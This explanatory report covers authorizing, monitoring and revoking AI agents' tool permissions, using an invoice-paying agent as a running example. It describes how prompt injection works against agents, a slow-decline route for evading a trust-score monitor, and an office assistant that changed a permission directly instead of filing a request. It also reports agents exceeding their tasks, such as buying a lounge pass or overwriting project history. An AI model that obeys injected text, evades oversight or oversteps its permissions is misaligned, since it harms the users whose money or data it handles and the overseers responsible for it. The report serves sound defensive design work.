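*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that authorizes each tool call and keeps a simple score of each agent's behaviour. An agent starts at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A normal outcome raises the score by 1% of its distance from 1. An anomaly, meaning a refused call or one that the surrounding software labels abnormal, multiplies the score by 0.7. Three anomalies in a row therefore take a new agent from 0.8 to 0.56, 0.392 and 0.274. The agent loses permission to write after the second anomaly and goes into a sandbox after the third, because its score is then below 0.3.

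Recovery is much slower. An agent at 0.56 needs 79 normal outcomes to get back to 0.8, the score the sample banking policy requires for sending money. Refused calls also count as anomalies, so if a false alarm takes the agent to 0.56 and it then tries twice to make a legitimate payment, both refusals lower its score again and it is sandboxed. Suresh and Gao tried 23 settings, and the legitimate request in each trial went through, but a builder should test this sequence before copying the numbers.

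The Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy (TRAP) separates the score from the permission. In Shihab, Felde and colleagues' *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026), the policy calculates a readiness score at regular intervals:

*g* = 0.5*T* + 0.3*S* − 0.2*R*

Here *T* is trust, *S* is the stability of the agent's operation and *R* is the risk of its current situation, each between 0 and 1. TRAP takes these three numbers as given. For the invoice agent, *T* might be the share of recent payments that matched a purchase order, *S* might reflect how regular the agent's calls are, and *R* might rise when the agent reads text from an unfamiliar sender.

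The score maps to one of six levels. TRAP attaches no permissions to them, so the last column is an example for Dana's company.

| Score | Level | Possible permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | 0 | None |
| 0.20 to just under 0.35 | 1 | Read invoices |
| 0.35 to just under 0.50 | 2 | Also draft payments |
| 0.50 to just under 0.65 | 3 | Also pay up to €1,000 |
| 0.65 to just under 0.80 | 4 | Also pay up to €5,000 |
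| 0.80 and above | 5 | Unused |

Authority rises slowly and falls at once:

1. If the score has dropped by more than 0.10 since the last interval, the agent moves down immediately to the level that matches its new score.
2. Otherwise, if the score has been at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current band for three intervals in a row, the agent moves up one level.
3. Otherwise, the level stays the same.

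With these weights no agent can climb to level 5. That would take a score of 0.85, and perfect marks give only 0.80.

If the invoice agent begins with *T* = 0.60, *S* = 0.70 and *R* = 0.30, then *g* = 0.30 + 0.21 − 0.06 = 0.45. If something goes wrong in interval 5 and all three readings are 0.50, *g* is 0.25 + 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.30.

| Interval | Score | What happens | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | Start | 2 |
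| 1 | 0.56 | One good interval | 2 |
| 2 | 0.57 | Two in a row | 2 |
| 3 | 0.58 | Three in a row, so the level rises | 3 |
| 4 | 0.59 | Level 4 would need 0.70 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.30 | The score falls by 0.29 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.56 | One good interval | 1 |
| 7 | 0.57 | Two in a row | 1 |
| 8 | 0.58 | Three in a row, so the level rises | 2 |

The agent needs three more good intervals to return to level 3, so recovering from one bad interval takes six good ones. The score is 0.58 in both interval 3 and interval 8, but the levels differ, so a log should record both the score and the level. Shihab and colleagues found identical readings with levels three apart, depending on what had happened before.

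Suppose that after interval 4 the score falls to 0.50, 0.41, 0.32, 0.23 and 0.14. No single drop exceeds 0.10, so the agent stays at level 3 and can keep paying €1,000 at a time, although a score of 0.14 corresponds to level 0.

### What the TRAP simulations measured

Shihab and colleagues ran TRAP on 100 artificial sequences of 100 intervals each. Conditions worsened at interval 40 and began to recover at interval 60. They compared TRAP with a symmetric rule that needs three observations to move the agent in either direction.

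When conditions worsened suddenly, TRAP cut the agent's level in the same interval, while the symmetric rule took two intervals longer. TRAP also began restoring access sooner, after an average of 10.7 intervals of recovery compared with 17.1. Under TRAP, 55.5% of increases came while trust was still below 0.60, compared with 48.0% under the symmetric rule.

The results reversed when the same decline took between 5 and 20 intervals. TRAP then left the agent with more authority than its score supported for 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 bad intervals, depending on the speed of the decline. The symmetric rule did so for about 10. An attacker who can control the pace would choose a slow decline. The obvious fix is to lower the level whenever the score has stayed below its band for a while. Shihab and colleagues suggest something similar but haven't tested it.

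None of these tests involved an agent. A random number generator produced the trust, stability and risk readings, and the researchers chose the weights and band edges without fitting them to data. The simulations are therefore good evidence of how the rule reacts to a given score, but no evidence that a real agent's score would fall when the agent became dangerous.

### A good record and a new injection

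Suppose the forged Harlow email arrives after 300 correct payments, when the agent's score is at its highest. Unless the monitor also checks the account number, the redirected payment looks like all the others, and the score stays high until someone notices the money is missing.

Suresh and Gao tested how often GPT-5.4 obeys an attacker, using the 949 attacked tasks in AgentDojo. Without outside checks, the model completed the user's task in 75.7% of runs and carried out the attacker's action in 33.2%. These total more than 100%, so it did both in at least 8.9% of runs, which a record of completed tasks would count as successes. With AgentCap in place, no attack succeeded and the model still completed 75.0% of the users' tasks. AgentCap checks, among other things, whether a payee's details came from a trusted source, and that check doesn't depend on the agent's past conduct.

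The agent also helps write its own record, since it chooses the calls, describes the results and explains its reasons. Anthropic faced this problem with auto mode, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the tool results, which might contain injected text.

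When Anthropic included both, the reviewer did worse. A version that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. But the restriction also means the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. A company can follow the same principle by calculating its trust score from the records of the gateway, the payments server and the bank, leaving out anything the agent wrote about itself.

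### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when harmful calls are rare. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 calls a day and one is harmful. The detector catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it raises 0.9 real alarms and 9,999 × 0.01, or about 100, false ones. The chance that a given alarm is real is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 99.99) ≈ 0.009

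or 0.9%. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless call in 11,000.

Auto mode's published error rates lead to a similar result. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. If one call in 10,000 were harmful, the reviewer would raise 40 false alarms for every 0.83 real ones, so about 2% of alarms would be real. This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different sets of actions and 52 is a small sample.

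Anthropic reached the 0.4% false alarm rate by reviewing calls in two stages. A fast filter flags 8.5% of harmless calls and misses 6.6% of the actions that went too far. A slower review then examines only the flagged calls. This cuts false alarms from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless calls, but raises the share of missed actions from 6.6% to 17%.

The harm done by 100 false alarms a day depends on what each one triggers. If a person spends three minutes on each, the company pays for five hours of work a day to find one harmful call. If each alarm suspends an agent, little work gets done. In auto mode, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to do the job, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. The user has to step in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is available at that point, the session ends.

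A trust score can work on the same terms. When it falls, the company can lower the agent's payment limit, hold the next payment for review or withdraw a permission the current step doesn't need. These responses do little harm if the alarm was false, and an attacker who fakes signs of trouble gains less from them than from a complete shutdown. When the score rises, the company can restore access, but only up to the fixed ceiling. The rule that compares the account number with the supplier directory should apply at every level, including the highest.

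### How often people say yes

Sending doubtful cases to a person works only if that person reviews them, and the published figures are discouraging. Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's earlier account, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless.

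Anthropic had a research vendor test 1,053 paid professional testers on a coding task. Partway through, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

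The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people guarding their own data may do better. Anthropic also published the result to justify making auto mode the default. But the decline over a session is hard to explain without consent fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because there are so many. NIST compares consent fatigue to "MFA bombing", where an attacker who has someone's password sends login requests to that person's phone until the person approves one to make them stop.

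Developers describe their own habits only slightly more favourably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of a fast tool.

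People outside the software industry also approve many requests, even when there are few prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

| How the system handled permissions | Prompts per person | Actions beyond the task that it blocked |
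|---|---|---|
| The person decided on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model cleared some actions and passed on the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person set a rule for each kind of action in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Rules set in advance did worst because most of them still left the decision to a person. People could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133.

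The sessions lasted about eleven minutes, so fatigue can't explain much of this. Some participants may have liked the agent's ideas. In the group that decided on every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few would mind. Yan counts this as a failure to block overreach, but the people who approved the call may have been happy with it. The Claude Code test is better evidence that people miss danger, because no sensible user would have wanted the planted commands to run.

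### Which actions deserve an interruption

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely inspect or control. For example, ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission setting covered, and users could not approve any in advance.

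There is disagreement about whether people should make these decisions at all. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that they must, because only the user knows some of the relevant facts, and no model can work out from "fix this bug" which risks the user would accept. Of the 21 production systems they examined in April, 15 asked for approval while the agent ran. Four months later, Anthropic had a model make most of these decisions in Claude Code instead of the user, and its figures suggest that the model is much better at spotting dangerous commands than users are.

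Both sides have a point, because recognizing danger and judging consent are different skills. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A model or a fixed rule can recognize danger without getting tired, but only the user can confirm whether they meant to permit it.

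Together with the earlier sorting of actions by harm and reversibility, this gives three cases:

- **No question needed.** The agent reads something harmless or makes a change that it can easily undo. Auto mode lets Claude edit files inside the project without review, because the version history preserves the old ones.
- **Refuse without asking.** A rule already gives the answer. If the account number doesn't match the supplier directory, a prompt only gives Dana a chance to approve a fraud.
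- **Ask a person.** The action is serious and hard to reverse, it fits the rules, and it depends on what somebody wants. For Dana, this covers a payment above €5,000 or an invoice for goods that a colleague says arrived damaged.

Developers make similar distinctions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, while 76.6% scrutinised requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely. Reading can still do harm, though, and 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data. When a request fit the task poorly, 67.3% were less willing to approve it, and an automatic reviewer could pass such requests to a person. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems.

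### What the person needs to see

Many approval prompts show a command without explaining its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects 290 reports of file damage and other trouble with agents, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt wasn't informative enough. For instance, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file.

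A prompt for Dana should state the effect in plain words, such as "Pay €8,000 to Harlow Paper". It should also show the account numbers from the payments server and the supplier directory, what the company owes, and whether she can cancel the payment afterwards. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) recommends also showing where the data came from, so that people can tell trusted sources from untrusted ones. Dana's screen would show that the amount comes from an email and the account from the supplier directory. Many users wouldn't trust the agent's own summary, since 62.6% of the developers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues had doubts about whether agents do what they claim.

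If Dana refuses a payment, she might mean that this draft is wrong or that the agent should stop trying to pay this supplier. If she can only answer "no", the agent may try to pay the supplier another way. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say which they mean.

Attackers can also use an approval window to steal secrets. MCP lets a server ask the user for more information during a task, and NIST warns that such requests may be used to obtain passwords. The protocol's specification warns against using them for sensitive information, so a company can tell its staff that a genuine approval request will never ask for a password.

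A company can test whether its reviewers are really checking an agent's proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also suggests planting proposals with serious mistakes and blocking them before they take effect. If reviewers approve the planted mistakes, the agent is in practice working unsupervised, even if the company's policy requires human approval.

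Better approval prompts won't catch every failure. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses 695 incidents with deployed agents and finds failures that an approval step would have missed. What users can see, stop and undo depends on how a company sets up the agent as well as on the model, so Dana also needs a button that stops the agent and a way to reverse its actions.

### Approving a whole plan

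An agent can ask less often if a person approves a plan instead of each step. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as a possible remedy for consent fatigue. People do seem to engage with plans. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely about how the user wants the program written rather than about safety, but someone who rejects a plan for any reason has probably read it.

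The best time to ask Dana for approval is after the agent has read the invoices and finished drafting, but before it pays anyone. At the start of her morning, the agent hasn't opened the invoices, so there is no plan worth approving. None of the 43 calls before the payments moves money, so the agent can make them without asking. The payments server can then show Dana all 14 payments in a single list, so she answers one prompt instead of 14 (one per payment) or 57 (one per call).

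The list also lets Dana see things that she would miss in separate prompts. If the agent had split an €8,000 invoice into two payments of €4,000, she would see both payments together, along with the total and any supplier that appears twice. As with a single payment, her approval covers only the exact drafts on the list.

For longer jobs, checking an agent's work partway through can save time. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and corrected their mistakes. A model placed checkpoints by comparing the time spent checking with the time lost if an early mistake forced the agent to start again. Tasks took 13.5% less time with these checkpoints than when people checked only at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred having them.

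Zhou and colleagues chose the checkpoints to save time, assuming that the agent could redo a failed step. That assumption doesn't hold for steps that can't be reversed, such as a payment to a thief. A company that uses their method should add a check before every serious irreversible step, even if this slows the job.

A plan can also mislead its reader. If the agent took an amount from a forged invoice, the amount will look as legitimate in a list of 14 as in a separate prompt. The payments server should therefore run its own checks before it builds the list, and put any line that needs judgement at the top.

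### Approvals that the software remembers

An "always allow" button also reduces the number of prompts, because the software applies the user's approval to later requests. Wang and colleagues object that this silently widens what the user trusts, and that the products they examined have no principled way to narrow it again.

Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule for shell commands, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts switched off. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary use can steadily widen what an agent may run without a new request.

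A remembered answer may not reflect what the user wants. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only show that the person was tired. When asked in advance, the people in Yan's study mostly wanted the agent to keep asking.

Companies can keep remembered approvals but limit each one to a single kind of action on named resources, give it an expiry date, and cancel it when the task, the tool or the agent's model changes. Asking Dana every morning whether her agent may read invoices would only train her to approve without thinking. The software could reasonably remember "Pay Harlow Paper up to €500 from this account until the end of the month", but "allow payments" would be too broad. Auto mode similarly suspends broad rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, and keeps narrow ones such as permission to run a code formatter.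 The suspended rules take effect again when the user leaves auto mode, so somebody still has to delete the ones that nobody needs.

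## Testing the checks, counting their cost and introducing them in stages

A policy document won't show standing approvals that nobody has deleted, or many other gaps. Dana's company may believe that every payment passes through its gateway, or that locking her account stops her agent within a minute. An assessor can test these beliefs by attempting forbidden payments and counting how many go through.

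### Five tests for the invoice agent

The tests need a copy of the system connected to a fake bank that moves no money. The fake bank keeps its own list of the payments it receives, because calls that bypass the gateway don't appear in the gateway's log. A script should send most of the forbidden calls, since a live model might not make them, and then the run wouldn't test the check.

| Test | What the assessor does | What counts as a pass |
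|---|---|---|
| Every route | Sends the same forbidden payment through the gateway, straight to the payments server, from the agent's command line, through a sub-agent and from a scheduled job | The fake bank receives nothing |
| Withdrawal mid-task | Locks Dana's account while the script is sending permitted payments, and keeps sending | The last success falls within the company's stated limit |
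| Reused grant | Presents an expired approval, a used one, and a valid one with a different account number | The payments server refuses all three |
| Changed agent | Switches the model, then in a separate run adds foreign transfers to the payments tool | The system suspends the grant before the next payment, unless the grant lists that change |
| Lost decision service | Disconnects the decision point, then makes it slow, then has it return nonsense | No payment goes out without a valid decision |

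The list of routes should cover everything the agent's credentials can reach, including routes the designers never meant it to use. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an office assistant whose job was to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant tried to change the permission directly instead of filing a request, although nobody had told it to.

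A product can also have a built-in route that skips a check. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) describes one in an agent product called FIA Workbench. In the laboratory version, every tool call in a scripted workflow goes through a permission check. In the real product, these calls go through a content filter but skip the approval check, which runs only in the product's other mode. An assessor who tested only the laboratory version would have missed this.

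The withdrawal test measures the time from the administrator's action to the last payment that reaches the fake bank. Suppose the administrator locks the account at 10:00:00 and the script sends a payment every nine seconds. If the last successful payment arrives at 10:02:06, access lasted 126 seconds after the lock and 14 payments went through. The result is the same even if the gateway acknowledged the lock at 10:00:02. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) therefore requires both a receipt from every gateway on a declared list and independent observation of what the tools did.

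The assessor should repeat this test for each way of withdrawing access, since removing Dana from a group may take far longer to take effect than locking her account. At least one run should include a job that the agent scheduled earlier. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* lists scheduled jobs among the things that can outlive a revoked token. It also treats a "cancelled" status from another system as evidence about that task only, so other work may still be running.

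The reuse test has to allow for legitimate retries. In Biometric Update's example, an employee confirms one request for access to one dashboard. If the system saves the request but its reply gets lost, it answers an identical retry with the original tracking number and creates nothing new. The payments server should treat a repeated payment request the same way.

The test of a changed agent should include some harmless changes, such as a new colour on the approval screen, so that the company learns how often its grants stop work needlessly.

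Yang's AgentTrust is a good precedent for testing what happens when the decision service becomes unavailable. It has 13 automated tests confirming that its own failures, including an unreachable language model, lead to review. Developers can rerun such tests after every update, when an old fault is most likely to return.

The Coalition for Secure AI wants companies to "prove control on demand". An assessor can test this by picking a payment from last month and asking the company to show, from its logs alone, which agent made it, for whom, with what permissions and under which version of the policy.

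### Which results to report

A gateway that refused every call would pass nearly all of these tests. The assessor therefore has to run ordinary work through the same system and report four measures together:

- Forbidden effects: how many forbidden attempts changed something, according to the fake bank or another affected system.
- Useful tasks completed: how many tasks the agent finished with valid permission at every step.
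- Wrongful refusals: what share of legitimate calls the system refused.
- Time to withdrawal: the seconds and the calls between the administrator's action and the last success, with the worst case as well as the average.

Santos-Grueiro recommends reporting whether an agent had permission alongside whether it completed the task. This shows both the work it finished without authority and the work it left unfinished because it safely refused to act. The report should also record attempts, because an agent that never tried to publish anything after losing permission may not have noticed the loss.

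A single accuracy figure can hide whether a checker's mistakes were too strict or too lenient. *AgentWall* (2026), which describes a checker for agents on a user's own computer, lists one failed test, in which the checker refused to allow the deletion of a temporary folder when it should have asked the user. That mistake is an inconvenience, but wrongly allowing a deletion could have destroyed somebody's work.

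Refused calls and failed tasks also need separate counts. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares the same tasks with and without a permission checker. Among the matched runs in which the checker refused a call, agents on all three models succeeded more often with the checker than without it. The refusals may have alerted the agents to mistakes in time to correct them.

A clean result from a few runs is weaker than it looks. If each attempt has a probability *p* of causing a forbidden effect, the chance of *n* clean attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test can't reasonably exclude:

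*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 30 clean attempts, *p* is 9.5%, so the true failure rate could still be almost one in ten. After 300, it is 1.0%. These figures hold only if the attempts are independent and their outcomes can vary, as with a live model. An assessor learns very little from sending the same request to a fixed rule 300 times, so the script should vary the route, the amount, the payee and the timing.

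### Why a fair comparison changes one control at a time

If the company installs a gateway in the same week that it upgrades its agent from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, and unauthorized payments fall by four-fifths, the gateway may have caused none of the drop. In its own tests, OpenAI found a drop of about that size from the change of model alone. To separate the two effects, the company has to run each model with and without the gateway, on the same tasks and with the same instructions.

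PORTICO's comparison isolated the effect of withdrawing permissions, because both versions issued the same permissions and only one withdrew them. Santos-Grueiro also tested whether hiding withdrawn permissions from the model matters. When they stayed visible, the model proposed more forbidden actions, but the monitor still blocked them all. The check at the moment of use therefore provided the protection, and hiding the options mainly reduced wasted attempts. A test that removed both features at once couldn't have separated these effects.

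In one speed test, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* replayed 998 authorization calls captured from 128 sessions. Replay works well for measuring speed because every version of the checker receives identical requests. But it can't measure how much useful work an agent completes, because a recorded agent doesn't react to a refusal.

### How much time the checks add

If an agent makes 400 calls an hour, a rule check that takes 10 milliseconds per call adds 4 seconds, a delay of about 0.1%. A model-based check that takes one second per call adds 400 seconds, or nearly seven minutes, a delay of about 11%.

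Published measurements cover an even wider range. The checkers in *aiAuthZ* (2026) and *AgentWall* apply rules locally, while the system in *Securing the Agent* (2026) consults a separate authorization server. *Governed MCP* (2026), *Agent-Sentry* (2026) and *PolicyGuard* (2026) describe checkers that use a language model to make at least some decisions. Most of these are research systems, but the figures for FIA Workbench come from the real product.

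| Source | What the system does | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| *aiAuthZ* | Applies rules at the gateway | 0.006 to 0.030 ms per decision |
| *AgentWall* | Applies rules on the user's computer | 0.198 ms on average |
| *Persona-Execution Separation* | Checks approval, filters content, writes a log entry | Medians of 1.27, 3.68 and 6.34 ms |
| *Securing the Agent* | Consults a server, applies rules, looks up the customer's data store | About 19 ms per search |
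| *Governed MCP* | Has a language model classify the call | About 358 ms per call |
| *Agent-Sentry* | Has a language model judge doubtful calls | 1.2 s per judged call |
| *PolicyGuard* | Has a language model compare the call with the policy and the conversation | Median 7.9 s, or 2.6 s with a smaller model |

Communication accounts for most of the time a rule-based check takes. In *Securing the Agent*, the trip to the authorization server takes about 14 of the 19 milliseconds, and applying the rules takes less than one. The full 19 milliseconds is short compared with the three to seven seconds a commercial model takes to reply.

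Laboratory figures can greatly overstate performance. Writing a log entry took 39 to 56 microseconds in the laboratory version of FIA Workbench, which writes to memory, and more than a hundred times as long in the product, which writes to a database. *Governed MCP* corrects the checker's capacity from 15 calls a second, given in an earlier version of the paper, to about 2.8. The earlier figure was based on the time the model needs for one token (a fragment of a word). The lower capacity would barely affect one agent, but 25 agents making 400 calls an hour each would use all of it, and calls would begin to queue well before the load reached that level.

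A cheaper design applies rules to every call and consults a model only about the doubtful ones. If the rule check takes *t*ᵣ, the model check takes *t*ₘ and a share *f* of calls needs the model, then *n* calls take an extra

*n* × (*t*ᵣ + *f* × *t*ₘ)

*Agent-Sentry* consults its model on 3.1% of decisions. At that rate, if a rule check takes 10 milliseconds and a model check takes 1.2 seconds, checking 400 calls adds 400 × (0.010 + 0.031 × 1.2), or about 19 seconds. Checking every call with the model alone would add 480 seconds. The saving depends on how reliably the rules flag doubtful calls, and a company with unusual work may have to send many more calls to the model.

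Dana's agent has time for a slow check where it matters. A 19-millisecond check on all 57 calls adds about a second to the morning's work. A 7.9-second model check on the 14 payments would add just under two minutes, a short delay to accept if it catches even an occasional bad invoice.

A gateway also adds delays unrelated to permission. *GatewayBench* (2026) compares MCP gateways and finds average tool-call times from about 0.1 to 5.4 seconds. The slowest gateway has the agent search for its tools and returns long lists of servers and tools each time. Buyers should therefore measure a gateway's delay with a realistic number of tools connected.

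Heavy traffic needn't slow a gateway much. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) reports a load test of a company's gateway for language models, in which doubling the request rate on two instances left the delay unchanged. But the test covered only basic work such as authenticating callers and routing requests. The delay in production depends on which policies the company switches on.

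### Caching brings old decisions back

An enforcement point can save time by storing a decision and reusing it when the same request comes up again, which is called caching. Until the stored decision expires, the service relies on a check made some minutes earlier, much as it did with a login.

The gateway also has to decide when a new request matches a stored decision. If it stores only "invoice agent, submit payment: permit", it will reuse that decision for a draft with the attacker's account number. A safe cache has to match on every fact the rule uses. The payment rule uses the balance remaining today, which changes after each payment, so its decisions are almost never reusable and every payment should get a fresh one.

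The 29 calls that only read something are better candidates for caching, because each needs one of just two permissions, to read Dana's mail or to look up suppliers. At 400 calls an hour, the morning's work takes about nine minutes, so with a five-minute cache the gateway would need at most four decisions for those 29 calls. At 19 milliseconds per decision, this saves about half a second. But the agent could keep reading confidential mail for up to five minutes after somebody locks Dana's account. Her company has little reason to accept that, although a company with thousands of agents might need a cache to keep its decision service from overloading.

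Keeping a copy of the rules beside the gateway gives most of the speed of stored answers, while still allowing a new decision for each call. It avoids the trip to a distant server, which took 53 milliseconds in the comparison that *aiAuthZ* cites. The decisions still depend on current facts, and a local copy of the supplier directory can go out of date just as a stored answer can. The company should update that copy whenever a record changes and set a maximum age in case an update gets lost.

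Model verdicts are the most tempting answers to store because they take the most compute to produce. AgentTrust stores them but limits how many it keeps and for how long.

### When the decision service is down

An enforcement point that gets no answer from the decision service can refuse the call (failing closed) or allow it (failing open). A decision service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. An agent that works around the clock at 400 calls an hour makes 288 calls in that time. All 288 go unchecked if the enforcement point fails open, whereas failing closed means the company loses or delays 288 pieces of work, most of them harmless.

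An attacker who can overload the decision service can choose when an outage happens, so failing open lets them switch off the checks. Failing closed lets them stop the company's work instead, but that is usually easier to repair than a stolen payment.

Under the Coalition for Secure AI's rule, the gateway for Dana's agent must fail closed, but the fallback can differ by action. The agent could continue to read invoices and prepare drafts for a few minutes based on recent decisions, while payments wait. When the service returns, each waiting payment needs a new decision, because the facts may have changed during the outage. The gateway should handle a slow service the same way, by setting a time limit and treating no response within that limit as a refusal.

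Refusing an action is sometimes riskier than allowing it. For example, an agent that shuts down overheating equipment could cause more damage by waiting. For such an action, the company can approve a narrow emergency rule in advance and store it where the agent can't edit it but can use it without the decision service.

### The order in which to introduce the controls

A company with ordinary login systems can't install all of this at once. The Coalition for Secure AI divides the work into three cumulative phases and advises companies to begin the first as soon as they have any agents. Phase 1 lets the company see its agents, phase 2 adds short-lived tokens and decisions based on context, and phase 3 adds continuous evaluation and delegation between organisations. The six steps below fit roughly within those phases.

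| Phase | Step | Change for the invoice agent | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inventory | The company records the agent's owner, purpose, tools and tokens | Every token that the payments server accepted last month has a named owner |
| 1 | Separate identity | The agent stops using Dana's account as its own | An administrator can disable the agent while Dana keeps working |
| 2 | Gateway | All tool calls pass through one enforcement point | The every-route test |
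| 2 | Narrow credentials | A token covers one draft for a few minutes | The reused-grant test |
| 2 | Checks on payments | The payments server compares the account, the debt and the remaining balance with trusted records | The lost-service test; forbidden payments all fail |
| 3 | Live withdrawal | Locked accounts, changed tools and finished tasks end access automatically | The mid-task and changed-agent tests |

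Each step makes the next one easier. The agent needs its own identity before the company can withdraw the agent's access separately, and the gateway's records show which permissions the agent uses before the company narrows them. For the first few weeks, the gateway can record what it would have refused without blocking anything, so that staff can correct mistakes before the rules interrupt real work.

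*Beyond Human Identity* (Mukhija and Gupta, 2026), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives a plan for the first three months. The company first makes an inventory of its agents, including unregistered pilot projects, and disables any that nobody claims. It then gives agents their own identities, starting with those that handle regulated data. Next, it picks one valuable agent and moves its permission rules out of the program's code into a separate policy. The invoice agent would be a sensible choice, since its mistakes cost money and its rules are easy to state.

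The coalition places human approval for critical actions in phase 3, which is too late for an agent that pays suppliers. Until the payment checks work, Dana's agent should only draft payments for a person to submit. Once the checks pass their tests, the company might let the agent pay up to €1,000, and later up to €5,000. From the agent's first day, the company also needs a manual way to stop it, even though automatic withdrawal comes last.

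### Where official guidance stands

The most relevant government project belongs to the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products. NIST (2026) published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues on 5 February and took comments until 2 April. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said the centre received around 650 emails, most with dozens of pages attached. More respondents wanted to extend existing standards than to create wholly new ones for agents.

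NIST has since released a summary of the comments. NCCoE invites feedback on the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, with no fixed deadline. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now have to use for AI.) In a separate project, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on 15 September for protecting identity and access tokens.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for agents to have their own identities, for access to be minimal, temporary and revocable, and for humans to be involved in higher-stakes actions. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and require a record that the agent can't alter. NIST says that "guardrails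 alone are insufficient" and acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle.

The principles will guide demonstrations for companies and for consumers. On 10 November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) still described the demonstration project as planned. The project's final product will be a practice guide with example designs and build instructions. No supplier can truthfully claim to follow the guide until it is published.

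NIST is also studying how to respond after an agent goes wrong. More than 400 people attended its workshop on AI incidents in May, and NIST published the workshop report in November. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* says that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that has access to many services. The report lists credential revocation and containment based on an agent's permissions as areas that need more attention. In December, IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* quoted David Soto, head of security at the vendor Trellix, describing the government's efforts as "barely starting".

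### How many organisations do this

The available surveys mostly concern the first step. Mukhija and Gupta cite research by the Cloud Security Alliance in which 51% of organisations reported no clear ownership of their AI identities, and 16% didn't track the creation of new AI credentials. In the same research, 47% of non-human identities, which include ordinary programs as well as agents, had gone unchanged for more than a year.

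IT Brew cites another survey by the alliance, in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one incident involving an agent that exposed data, disrupted operations or lost money. That figure doesn't distinguish a brief outage from a disaster like the one at PocketOS, or show which controls the affected companies had.

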